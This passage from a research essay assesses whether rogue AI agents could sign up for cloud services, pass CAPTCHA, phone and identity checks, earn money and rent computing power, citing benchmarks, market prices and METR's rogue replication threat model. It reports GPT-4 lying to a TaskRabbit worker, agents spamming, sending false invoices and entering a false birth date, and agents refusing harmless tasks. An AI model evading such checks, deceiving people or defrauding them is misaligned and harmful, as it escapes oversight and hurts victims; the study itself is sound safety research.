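
1. Choose typical attacks. They analysed over 12,000 real cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, together with records of past breaches, and settled on seven typical attack chains. These include phishing, malware and attacks that exploit a previously unknown flaw.
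2. Find the bottlenecks. They used breach records and expert estimates to work out which phases of each attack cost the attacker most.
3. Design tests for the costly phases. The tests measure how far a model reduces the time, skill or number of failures involved.
4. Run the tests and combine the results into a score for how much the model would lower the cost of an attack.

For the second stage, ten offensive security specialists at Google studied 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. They estimated how many working days and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI tools. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the time to money using a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources. On average, weaponization (preparing the malicious code) took 36% of the total,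 reconnaissance 19% and installation 3%.

These estimates are rough. One or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack, and a single attack can dominate an average. The final phase, in which the attackers pursue their objective, cost $525,000 on average with SolarWinds included and $16,500 without it. The 10% threshold is also generous, because an equal share among seven phases would be 14%, so a phase can count as a bottleneck while costing less than average.

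The team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. That score is now only history, but the method has outlasted it.

Its method of listing the typical routes, finding the limiting steps and then building tests for those steps would suit an agent trying to support itself, but its estimates of human effort would not. A Google security expert can open an email account or photograph a passport in minutes, so neither step would approach 10% of the total effort. A bottleneck analysis based on human effort would therefore filter out the mundane steps that an agent might find hardest. The analyst would have to use the agent's own failure rates and costs, which means running at least some trials before deciding what to test in depth. The analyst would also lack thousands of real cases of self-supporting agents from which to choose typical routes.

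### Testing the multiplication method

All of this assumes that multiplying the rates of single steps gives roughly the right rate for the whole. Work by Anterola and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that. While trying to express AI companies' different danger thresholds in common units, they used two methods to estimate the chance that an AI-assisted attacker would take over a company's network.

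The first method was multiplication. They took rates for eight phases from an earlier study of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms:

| Phase | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1.00 |
| Initial access | 0.60 |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 0.50 |
| Privilege escalation (gaining more rights) | 0.70 |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 0.65 |
| Collection of data | 0.90 |
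| Exfiltration (copying data out) | 0.85 |
| Impact, such as a ransom | 0.80 |

The product is 0.084. For the second method they used a test of the whole chain. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 runs out of 10, which gives 0.60. Anterola and colleagues treat the two numbers as estimates of the same quantity. They differ about sevenfold, and the paper leaves the discrepancy as an open question. (Its headline harm figures use the 0.60.)

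Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. With only ten runs, the exact 95% interval around 6 out of 10 is wide, from about 0.26 to 0.88, but it still excludes 0.084. An earlier report on the same model gave 3 out of 10, and the interval around that result, 0.07 to 0.65, just includes 0.084. So the direction of the gap is probably right, but its size is very uncertain.

A better explanation is that the two methods measured different things. The phase rates describe ransomware, whereas the test ended in control of the network. The test also used a fixed way in, while the product includes a 40% chance of failing to get in. Setting initial access to 1 raises the product to 0.14, and removing the ransom phase as well raises it to 0.17. When Anterola and colleagues varied only lateral movement and exfiltration, the original product stayed between about 0.05 and 0.12. Making all of these changes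 in the agent's favour gives about 0.24, which is close to the bottom of the interval for the test but well short of 0.60.

The rates also came from a 2025 study, so they could not have reflected Mythos Preview's abilities. Each test run had a budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and success rose steadily with the budget. A budget that large lets an agent retry a phase within the same run, which a single success rate per phase may not account for.

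The remaining issue is dependence between steps. The formula calls for conditional rates, but Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between stages. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple example to show how much this can matter. Suppose two steps both succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each succeeds half the time, so multiplying the rates gives one quarter, but the true chance of both succeeding is one half. Something similar happens when a model good enough to pass one phase is likely to be good enough for the next.

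The mismatch changes which phase looks like the bottleneck, as well as the total. By the borrowed rates, execution is the hardest phase and exfiltration is one of the easiest, but the researchers who ran the simulated network found that lateral movement and exfiltration were the obstacles. A defender who relied on the borrowed rates would have strengthened the wrong phase.

### Which way does the error go?

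Wan and colleagues ran a more direct comparison, because they measured the single steps and the chains with the same models in the same simulated services. Their chains had up to 20 subtasks. For chains of two, multiplication worked almost perfectly, predicting 84.4% against an observed 84.3%. For chains of 20 it predicted 41.4%, and the models achieved 74.4%. (These figures leave out two simulated services in which most of the longer chains defeated every model.)

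Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that models which handle the early parts of a service tend to handle the later parts too, as in the coin example. The other is that the grading checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on. Successful runs on the longest chains typically took about 14 actions, so some of the 20 supposedly necessary steps were not needed. They regard this partly as an artefact, but the same thing could easily happen with a tree of self-support. If an analyst lists a step under an AND that a resourceful agent can skip, the product will be too low.

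There is also evidence that multiplying per-step success rates can overestimate an agent's chance of completing a task. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, finds that agents which get most individual actions right often fail the whole task. Multiplication predicts this too, since 20 steps at 90% each give only a 12% chance of success. But the synthesis also suggests that success falls faster with task length than a constant failure rate would imply, because agents are poor at noticing and undoing early mistakes. If so, an unnoticed error makes later steps harder, and success rates measured from a clean start are too optimistic.

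Recovery from errors may explain why studies reach different conclusions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models an agent as on track, carrying an uncorrected error, or failed. An agent carrying an error can either recover or fail, so long-run survival in this model depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs its errors. A tree with one rate per step leaves out this ability, even though it affects every route.

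An intermediate approach is to split a task into milestones, estimate the chance of reaching each one and combine the estimates. This helps when complete successes are too rare to count. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) found that this method gives steadier estimates than counting successes but underestimates the true success rate on many realistic tasks.

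In the three direct comparisons, combining results for the individual steps tended to underestimate what agents could do. Three comparisons are too few to establish a rule, and the sevenfold gap partly reflects borrowed numbers. But in a safety assessment, underestimating capability is a worse error than overestimating it. A low product of step rates is therefore weak evidence that an agent could not complete a route, and a test of the whole route should override it where one exists. The step rates are still useful for choosing which steps to examine first.

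### Averaging instead of multiplying

An evaluator can also combine scores by averaging them. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score a model on 29 tasks, which they group into 13 aspects and then into three factors: misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They average the scores within each factor, then multiply the three factors together because they think loss of control needs all three at once, much like an AND.

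The score has some predictive value. Across 13 models, it correlated at 0.84 with how often they failed in 400 simulated cases, where a failure meant that the model carried out a harmful objective without the monitor noticing. The correlation was weaker, at 0.57, across individual combinations of model and scenario. The scenarios were also built from the same aspects as the score, which should make them easier to predict. The score ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, while one model, Qwen3.5-27B, failed in about 32% of cases, so the score can't be read as a probability of failure. Huang and colleagues list the interactions between factors and the realism of the simulations as open problems.

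The averaging is the weak point when looking for a limiting step. One of the 29 tasks measures self-replication by aggregating success rates on subtasks such as retrieving the weights, copying files between machines and deploying the copy. That task counts for half of the "autonomy" aspect, which counts for a third of the capability factor. A model that scored zero on self-replication and perfectly on everything else would still have a capability score of 0.83. Letting strength in one area make up for complete failure in another is reasonable for a general measure of danger, but wrong for a route on which every step is necessary.

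The replication subtasks also cover only files, machines and commands. They don't require a model to open an account, prove an identity or pay a bill, so a model could score perfectly on them and still be unable to rent a server.

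## Can AI agents open accounts and pass identity checks?

To rent a server, a customer usually fills in a sign-up form that asks for an email address and often includes a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. The provider may then text a code to the customer's phone, and stricter providers also require a selfie and a photo of an identity document. After sign-up, the provider can monitor the customer's activity and close the account at any time. There is plenty of evidence on how AI agents handle CAPTCHAs but very little on how they handle the other checks.

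### The sign-up page and the email address

Some websites block an agent before it reaches the sign-up form. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) tested popular and less popular sites and found that about one in five refused an agent that declared itself as AI. Most of these refusals were not stated in any published policy. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, examined the technical headers that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent sends to websites and found that it does declare itself. But sites cannot verify the name an agent gives, and an agent running without permission would have little reason to give an honest one. The one-in-five figure therefore mainly describes how websites treat legitimate agents.

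An email address shows only that the applicant can read messages sent to it. The price of email accounts suggests that this is a very low barrier. *Identity Amortization* (2026), which models the cost of creating false accounts in bulk, uses a published price of $5 per thousand email accounts. That price is old, and because it is what sellers charge people, it does not show whether an AI agent can fill in the sign-up form by itself. None of the results below includes a separate score for that step.

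### Tests for humans

A CAPTCHA is an automatic test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bus. Websites use CAPTCHAs to stop programs from opening accounts in bulk.

Until recently, most tests of web agents left out CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticizes well-known benchmarks such as VisualWebArena and AgentBench for discarding pages that had them. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead says that VisualWebArena runs its own copies of websites and that another benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, removed the protected sites. Either way, an agent could score well without facing a step that might have stopped it on the real web. An analyst building an attack tree could not have used those scores to estimate whether an agent would get past a CAPTCHA.

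Luo and colleagues built 225 CAPTCHA puzzles of 20 types, including sliders, jigsaws, counting tasks and icons to click in order. They left out distorted text because simple programs can already read it. The agents worked in a real browser, using screenshots to choose their actions. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40% of the puzzles. Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25% each, and people solved 93.3%.

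o3's 40% score is a rough estimate. According to the description of the experiment, each agent was given each type of puzzle once, so the score would amount to 8 puzzles out of 20, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 64%. The software connecting the models to the browser may also have lowered their scores. Zhang and colleagues point out that it cannot make some of the fine mouse movements that certain puzzles need, so some failures may be due to the software rather than the models.

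Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL* (short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), ran a more informative test in June 2026. They gave eight models ten families of CAPTCHA and varied the conditions. In the basic condition the puzzle stood alone on a clean page. In others the page contained distracting or deceptive material, or the puzzle itself was harder. In the last condition a correct answer was not enough, and the agent's recorded clicks and drags also had to be consistent with a genuine attempt at the puzzle. These are the success rates of the five strongest models, in per cent:

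| Model | Clean page | Distracting page | Harder puzzles (5 families) | Answer only (8 families) | Answer and process (same 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 65.8 | 26.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 9.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 29.6 | 5.0 |

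The other three models solved between 9% and 20% of the puzzles on clean pages. All five models in the table read distorted text almost perfectly, but the best score for clicking icons in the right order was 55.5%. An agent's chance of passing therefore depends heavily on which puzzle a website uses.

The last two columns matter most for sign-up, because real services also look at behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24% when scoring also covered the process, and lost its lead to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Song and colleagues wrote the process rules themselves and say the rules do not reproduce a real service's full bot detection, so an actual website could be stricter or more lenient. Their main results also include no human score. If the rules would reject many people too, they would be too strict for a real website to use.

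CaptchaArena, from September 2026, uses the puzzle types of Open CaptchaWorld but has 4,000 test puzzles, 200 of each type. Three commercial models scored between 49% and 69%, against 94% for people. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, solved 11% of the puzzles without special training, largely because it seldom submitted an answer. After training on 12,000 other puzzles it solved 70.5%, and a further round of training raised that to 71.7%. A low score from a model without special training is therefore weak evidence of a lasting barrier, at least if someone has the time and money to train it.

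Retries helped this model less than one might expect. After the first round of training, it solved 86% of puzzles at least once in five tries. If the tries had been independent, its 70.5% success rate on a single try would have given 99.8%. The failures were concentrated in a few puzzle types, so an agent that fails a puzzle of one of those types will probably fail it again.

In July 2025 the press reported that ChatGPT agent had clicked through a box labelled "I am not a robot". The OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025), an entry in its register of AI incidents, classes the episode as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm but had not yet done so. The reports do not conflict with the 40% that Luo and colleagues had published two months earlier, because a checkbox of this kind usually sets no puzzle unless the service finds something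 suspicious about the visitor or the browser. Passing it shows only that the service let the agent through on that occasion. Some websites may have let the agent in deliberately, since it identifies itself to them. Without a count of failed attempts, there is also no success rate to put in a tree.

### Paying a person to clear the check

An agent that cannot solve a CAPTCHA may be able to pay someone who can. In the standard example, from tests of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and lied to him about being a robot. Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) is typical of the press coverage. The full transcript, in *The TaskRabbit example* by ARC Evals (now METR), shows considerably more human help than the headlines suggested.

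The evaluators came up with the idea of hiring a person. Their opening instructions told the model that it could not complete CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use a paid CAPTCHA-solving service, and that its task was to hire a human to open an account there. They also supplied a TaskRabbit account, an email account, a phone number, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no working browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it, described the resulting pages in text, and was "fairly forgiving" when its commands were unclear.

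Within those limits, the model wrote the advertisement, offered $20, chose a worker and answered his questions, and he soon opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and planned to hand the problem to a second copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model sent the worker a screenshot and he replied with the answer, but the website then presented a second puzzle.

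The worker then asked, with a laugh, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It told him that it had a vision impairment, a lie nobody had scripted. The worker solved the second puzzle too, and the model gave him five stars and a 10% tip on a bill of $28.64. The CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model submitted his answer. The researcher ended the run there, so the model never got into the account.

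ARC Evals say they allowed such help to explore abilities just beyond the models of the time, and that they used stricter rules in their later report. Not every reader would have noticed the help. The online essay *Modern-day Ghost Stories* notes that the main text of ARC's original account described the model navigating to TaskRabbit, while a note that readers had to hover over to see explained that a researcher had simulated the browsing.

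The episode is good evidence that a 2023 model could deceive a person in conversation, but poor evidence that it could have arranged the whole transaction alone. It also shows a weakness in the check itself, since a CAPTCHA tests whether a human solved the puzzle, and that human need not be the customer. An attack tree would therefore include "pay somebody to solve it" as an alternative to "solve the CAPTCHA". *Identity Amortization* uses an older published price of $0.70 per thousand for CAPTCHAs solved by people. The puzzle is unlikely to be the bottleneck for an agent that has even a little money and a way to spend it.

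### Phone numbers

Many services text applicants a code and ask them to type it in. This shows that the applicant can receive messages at a working number, and makes it harder for one person to open many accounts. Agent benchmarks again provide little evidence about whether agents can pass this check. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from CaptchaArena's) tested agents on live websites but excluded any task that required a phone code or a government identity document. There were practical reasons for this, but it creates the same problem that Luo and colleagues complained about, at a later step in the sequence.

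Prices are better documented. There is an open market in phone verifications, where sellers with large stocks of phone numbers receive the code on a customer's behalf. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in the journal *Science*, tracked daily prices on this market for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of one verification over the year to July 2025:

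| Country of the phone number | Average price |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The cost also varied by platform. Worldwide, a verification cost an average of $0.08 for Meta, $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

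If buyers pay for failed attempts, a successful verification costs more than the listed price. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big seller and more than 90% of the time with another. At the average American price of $0.26, each success would cost about $1.24 with the first seller and at most $0.29 with the second. Both amounts are tiny compared with the cost of renting the specialised processors that a large model needs.

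So a phone check probably does little to stop an agent that can already make payments, although it would still stop one with no money. The next section covers whether agents can make payments. The table also suggests that the check could be made more expensive to pass. A number from Japan costs about 19 times as much as one from the United States. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. An identity check at the phone company therefore makes the phone checks at other companies more expensive to get around.

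### Identity documents and selfies

A Know Your Customer (KYC) check requires more than the earlier steps. The provider checks whether the document is genuine, whether the face in the selfie matches it, and often whether a live person is in front of the camera.

The main published test results come from RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills needed for self-replication. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the tasks include passing the KYC checks required for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60%.

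The 60% success rate pools 11 evaluations that range from obtaining weights to staying on a machine afterwards. The institute gives no separate score for identity (KYC) checks. Its results show that the strongest models did best at obtaining computing power and money, the early stages where an agent would be expected to face such a check.

The institute withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so it is also hard to tell how simple the simulated checks were. It describes the tasks as simplified versions of real actions and warns that success in them does not guarantee success in a real setting. A simulation can test whether an agent understands what a form requires and responds in the expected format. It is much harder to simulate a bank that compares the application with other records, asks for a live video call, or refers a doubtful case to an experienced fraud investigator.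 These steps make real checks difficult, so the simulated checks may be much easier to pass.

The 2026 threat matrix and Bengio and colleagues both note failures at identity checks. These failures are compatible with the institute's numbers if models had become good at the simplified tasks but remained poor at real ones. Nobody has published a success rate for agents at a real bank or cloud provider that would show whether this is the case, and one would be hard to obtain lawfully without the provider's help.

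Prices give a rough second measure. *SoK* (2023), a paper on verifying that online users are real and distinct people, put the cost of a fake identity document at $200. That is several hundred times the American price of a phone verification, and the document might still fail the check. Buying an account that somebody else has already verified could be cheaper. *SecuritySnack*, from the security firm DomainTools, describes shops that advertise ready-made accounts, including cloud accounts, advertising accounts at prices from £5 to €300, and Chinese accounts that have supposedly passed the country's real-name check. DomainTools recorded what the shops advertised, which doesn't establish whether the accounts work or for how long. The gap between the two phone sellers is a reason for caution.

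If a provider requires a document check, that step is the most likely bottleneck on current evidence. It is the only step that looks difficult from both the published judgements about agents and the prices. The evidence is limited, though, and an agent would not face the check at a provider that asks only for an email address and a card.

### Review after sign-up

An agent that passes every check at sign-up can still be caught later, because the provider can keep monitoring the account. Common warning signs include unusual typing and clicking patterns, links to accounts known to be abusive, and repeated failed attempts. *Identity Amortization* cites a study of Google accounts in which 58% of abusive accounts belonged to groups of five or more sharing a phone number. An agent that reuses one number for several accounts therefore makes them easier to find together.

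ClawBench comes closest to showing how agents fare under this kind of scrutiny. It tests them on 153 everyday tasks, such as making a purchase, booking an appointment or applying for a job, on 144 live websites. The researchers blocked only the final request, so that no order or application went through. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks, and all eight failed the same 68 tasks.

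Anti-bot and verification systems frequently stopped the agents. In recordings of the runs, the agents also typed unnaturally and made none of the mouse movements a person would make. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a median of 120 browser actions on failed runs and 64 on successful ones, so it, at least, did not fail by giving up too soon. Some of the extra actions were repeated attempts to get past anti-bot walls. A person who notices that a site has blocked them will usually stop, but an agent that carries on gives the site more reason to ban it. Anton Dek, another leader of the phone-price study, says that some platforms ban an internet address after a failed registration, which would make each retry harder than the last.

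These runs lasted up to half an hour. The CAPTCHA tests ended when the agent submitted its answer or ran out of steps. No published benchmark measures whether an agent can keep an account open for weeks.

### Inability or refusal

Agents also failed ClawBench tasks by refusing to complete them. Some declined harmless tasks that had real consequences, citing safety policies, and six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation step but did not press the button. Zhang and colleagues count these runs as failures, which is reasonable in a test of useful assistants. An assessment of loss-of-control risk has to separate refusal from inability, because a refusal reflects a model's propensities rather than a limit on its capabilities.

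GPT-5.4 completed 6.5% of the ClawBench tasks, yet in *HLL* it solved 70% of CAPTCHAs on clean pages and did as well on cluttered ones. Live websites are harder, but lack of skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The model averaged 13 actions per task, while most of the other models averaged between 42 and 86, and it ended 85 of its 153 runs itself. The published counts of how runs ended don't separate refusals from cases where the model was stuck.

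Developers train models to refuse, but other people can undo that training. The UK AI Security Institute notes that anyone who has an open model's weights can remove its safeguards quickly and cheaply. The same would apply to stolen weights. GPT-5.4's 6.5% result is a fair guide to what an ordinary user could have achieved with it in April 2026. A copy retrained to comply might do much better on the same websites, though the websites' own defences, which apply to every agent regardless of its training, could still stop it.

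## Can AI agents earn money and pay for computing power?

An agent needs at most a few dollars to get past CAPTCHAs and phone verification codes. Renting a machine costs far more, and the charge recurs every month. An agent that cannot earn money would have to pay it from whatever funds it started with.

### METR's threat model

METR's November 2024 essay *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* makes the best-known case that AI agents could earn enough to pay for their computing power.

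1. The weights of a capable model spread, through theft, a leak or open release.
2. Some copies end up under nobody's control, perhaps because somebody deliberately sets them loose.
3. These agents earn money. METR's main example is business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and gets a firm to send a payment. METR estimated that agents with 5% of that market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.
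4. They spend the money on computing power. An agent has no legal standing, so it cannot sign a contract in its own name. METR thought that sellers' basic identity checks probably wouldn't hold back a competent agent. It also pointed to gaming graphics cards, which shops sell to anyone and which it put at about 10% of the computing power then used to run AI models.
5. They spread across many small sites that the authorities struggle to find, and grow to a population of thousands or possibly millions.

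METR looked for a step that would stop this and found no decisive barrier. That conclusion applies only to agents that are already competent at each step, and it is compatible with a low chance of success. If each of the five steps worked half the time, none would be a decisive barrier, yet all five would succeed only about 3% of the time. But one success may be enough if the surviving agent can copy itself.

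By late 2026, the first step no longer requires stealing weights. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks a dozen or so large models that anyone can download, led by Kimi K3.1 Pro, Tencent Hy4 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The third step looks weaker than it did. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey from August 2025, listed the remaining gaps in autonomous replication as identity checks, lasting deployments and realistic security measures. Tests since then suggest that it should also have listed earning money.

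### Agents that ran businesses

Andon Labs, a startup that studies AI agents by having them run real businesses, reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly helped them. The agents used tools well and handled small tasks, but they planned badly and often prioritized pleasing customers over making money.

In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000 and a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and Mona had spent more than $16,000, some of it on setting up. Mona handled the paperwork well, arranging electricity and internet, obtaining a permit for outdoor seating, advertising for staff and opening accounts with wholesalers.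 But it was bad at remembering what it had already bought, and it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs team member blamed the limited amount of text the model could keep in view. This pattern is discouraging for an agent trying to support itself, which would open an account once but have to manage its spending for as long as it ran.

The most recent test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, in which three leading models each thought up and ran five online businesses. All 15 lost money. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business started with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting and email. The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required delivery within 24 hours.

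| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

An agent could rank highly by doing little. Astra came first because it spent the least, and it read the delivery rule so literally that it turned paying customers away. Fable sold energy-code reports to builders and funeral programmes to families, but its losses imply that it spent about $2.45 for every dollar it took in. All 12 sales came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's bought something, compared with roughly 4% for businesses run by humans. At the human rate, Fable's revenue would have been about $1,640, close to the roughly $1,710 it spent, if the extra sales had cost nothing to fulfil. Faisal reports that Andon Labs thinks models cannot yet run a profitable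 business alone but are getting close. That seems fair, although 77 hours in the run-up to Christmas is a short and unusual trial, and the losses leave out the cost of running the models.

Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts, so the agents did not have to pass the identity checks for opening them. Some of the remaining paperwork still caused problems. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, but Neon entered one twice. These are differences in propensity, which retraining could remove.

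An agent outside human control would not have to follow Andon Labs' rules either. Bottleneck Labs, which also tests agents on live businesses, set fewer limits. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes the lab's first trial, in which an agent took over a small iPhone app for 24 hours with $350 and instructions to grow it as much as possible. The agent made several sound changes to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users and made no revenue.

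In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300 and a computer for 72 hours and told them to make as much money as they could. Their reported revenue was $0. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job-seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that providers blocked it, and it then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the time, and one slept for over 40 hours without a break.

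The agents' failure to earn anything in this trial is weaker evidence about crime than it looks, because Bottleneck Labs cancelled the false invoices immediately and nobody can tell how many recipients would have paid. METR's estimate depends on this kind of income and will be hard to check, since letting real victims pay would be fraud. The trial does show that crude fraud attracts attention quickly. Email providers blocked one agent, and someone publicly complained about another.

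A few reports describe agents earning money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) mentions one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. It also cites the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, on which a leading agent delivered acceptable work 2.5% of the time. That score is too old to describe the models of late 2026. The UK AI Security Institute found that the strongest models of 2025 did comparatively well at obtaining money in its simplified tasks. The losses above therefore probably reflect something the simulations left out, such as customers who are free to ignore the seller.

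### A break-even sum

Qu and colleagues give a condition for an agent that pays its own way:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a month. The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside software, renting machines and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work. If the agent runs its own model on a rented machine, the rent covers both the first and third costs.

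DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a reasonable model for this calculation because it ranks near the top of the downloadable models and is smaller than most of its rivals. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the makers of the model-running software vLLM, puts the weights at 511 gigabytes. They fit on four of Nvidia's H200 processors if part of the model is kept in the machine's ordinary memory, or on a standard machine with eight. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks 75 providers, gives a median price of $4.61 an hour for one H200 in November 2026, or about $3,365 for a month of 730 hours.

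| Machine | Hourly rent | Monthly rent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 H200s at the cheapest listed price ($2.09) | $8.36 | $6,100 |
| 4 H200s at the median price | $18.44 | $13,500 |
| 4 H200s at the dearest listed price ($13.78) | $55.12 | $40,200 |
| 8 H200s at the median price | $36.88 | $26,900 |

An agent renting at the median price would therefore have to earn about $13,500 a month after other expenses. A bigger model would cost more to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That is too much for one eight-processor machine, and two would cost about $53,800 a month. Processors listed at these prices may also be unavailable. Sarı found that only 30% of listings for the older H100 were marked as available, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster of processors to "trying to buy drugs".

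One agent would waste most of such a machine. On four H200s, vLLM finds room for about 20 million tokens of working text, enough for 20 copies with a million tokens each. Split 20 ways, the rent comes to roughly $670 per copy per month, less than the blogging agent would have made if its good week had repeated itself. (Twenty copies writing the same sort of blog might earn much less each.)

Instead of renting a large machine, an agent could pay a company that already runs the model, though the company could cut the agent off. Artificial Analysis lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.18 per million tokens. The agent that ran the iPhone app read 320.7 million tokens in 24 hours, which would cost about $58 at that price, or $1,750 over a month.

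The cost per copy could therefore range from several hundred dollars a month to tens of thousands, depending mainly on how many copies share a machine. But whether an agent can support itself depends most on what each copy earns before paying for computing. In Andon Labs' test, that figure was negative for all 15 businesses, so they would have lost money even with free computing power. If the figure becomes clearly positive, sharing a machine makes the rent quite easy to cover, and an agent could become self-supporting even if processor prices stay the same.

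The same prices allow a rough check on METR's population estimate. If agents took $200 million a year from fraud and spent all of it on renting hardware, they could rent about 1,240 machines with four H200s each, enough to run some 25,000 copies. At November 2026 prices, METR's revenue estimate is therefore consistent with a population of thousands of agents. A million copies would cost about $8 billion a year.

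### Cryptocurrency and the returning identity check

An agent could keep its income in a cryptocurrency wallet without passing the Know Your Customer (KYC) check that a bank would require. The wallet requires no check because it is essentially a secret key, and whoever has the key controls the funds. Agents can already create these wallets, as the 2026 threat matrix noted.

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that such access removes an important means of control. A government can order a bank to freeze an account or stop a payment, but generally nobody can do that on a blockchain, the shared ledger that records cryptocurrency transactions. Nobody can reverse a payment either, and the ledger shows an address instead of a name. They conclude that the mere ability to use cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability in an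 AI system.

That goes too far as a claim about self-support, since a new wallet is empty. A wallet lets an agent store money but doesn't help it earn any, and it may create new ways to lose it. Marino and Juels describe an agent that meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000, and another that an attacker tricked into handing over $100,000. A bank might have reversed both payments. The main success story is Terminal of Truths. People gave this agent a wallet containing a joke token, and the agent's promotion of the token helped push its value above $1 million. But the agent didn't have to acquire the token, and the token is worth less than its market price suggests if selling would lower that price.

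Identity checks usually return when money leaves the blockchain. KYC rules usually target exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into dollars and companies that hold keys for customers. The issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency, can block or freeze particular funds. Marino and Juels acknowledge all these controls but think uneven enforcement leaves gaps.

An agent wouldn't need an exchange if it could spend cryptocurrency directly on what it needs. Qu and colleagues name services that accept it for access to AI models, and say that some cloud providers are starting to accept it for machines. But a seller that takes cryptocurrency can still demand an identity document, which is a harder obstacle for an agent than the payment method. Qu and colleagues also point out that an agent that can fund itself but cannot yet copy itself still depends on one host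 or one account, and whoever closes that account stops the agent, however much money it has.

In the worked tree, cryptocurrency therefore adds an OR branch under "a payment" and leaves "an identity check" as it was.

### Payment systems built for agents

In 2024, companies began building ways for agents to pay, and the main standards arrived in 2025. Some of these standards are for identified customers and others are for unidentified ones.

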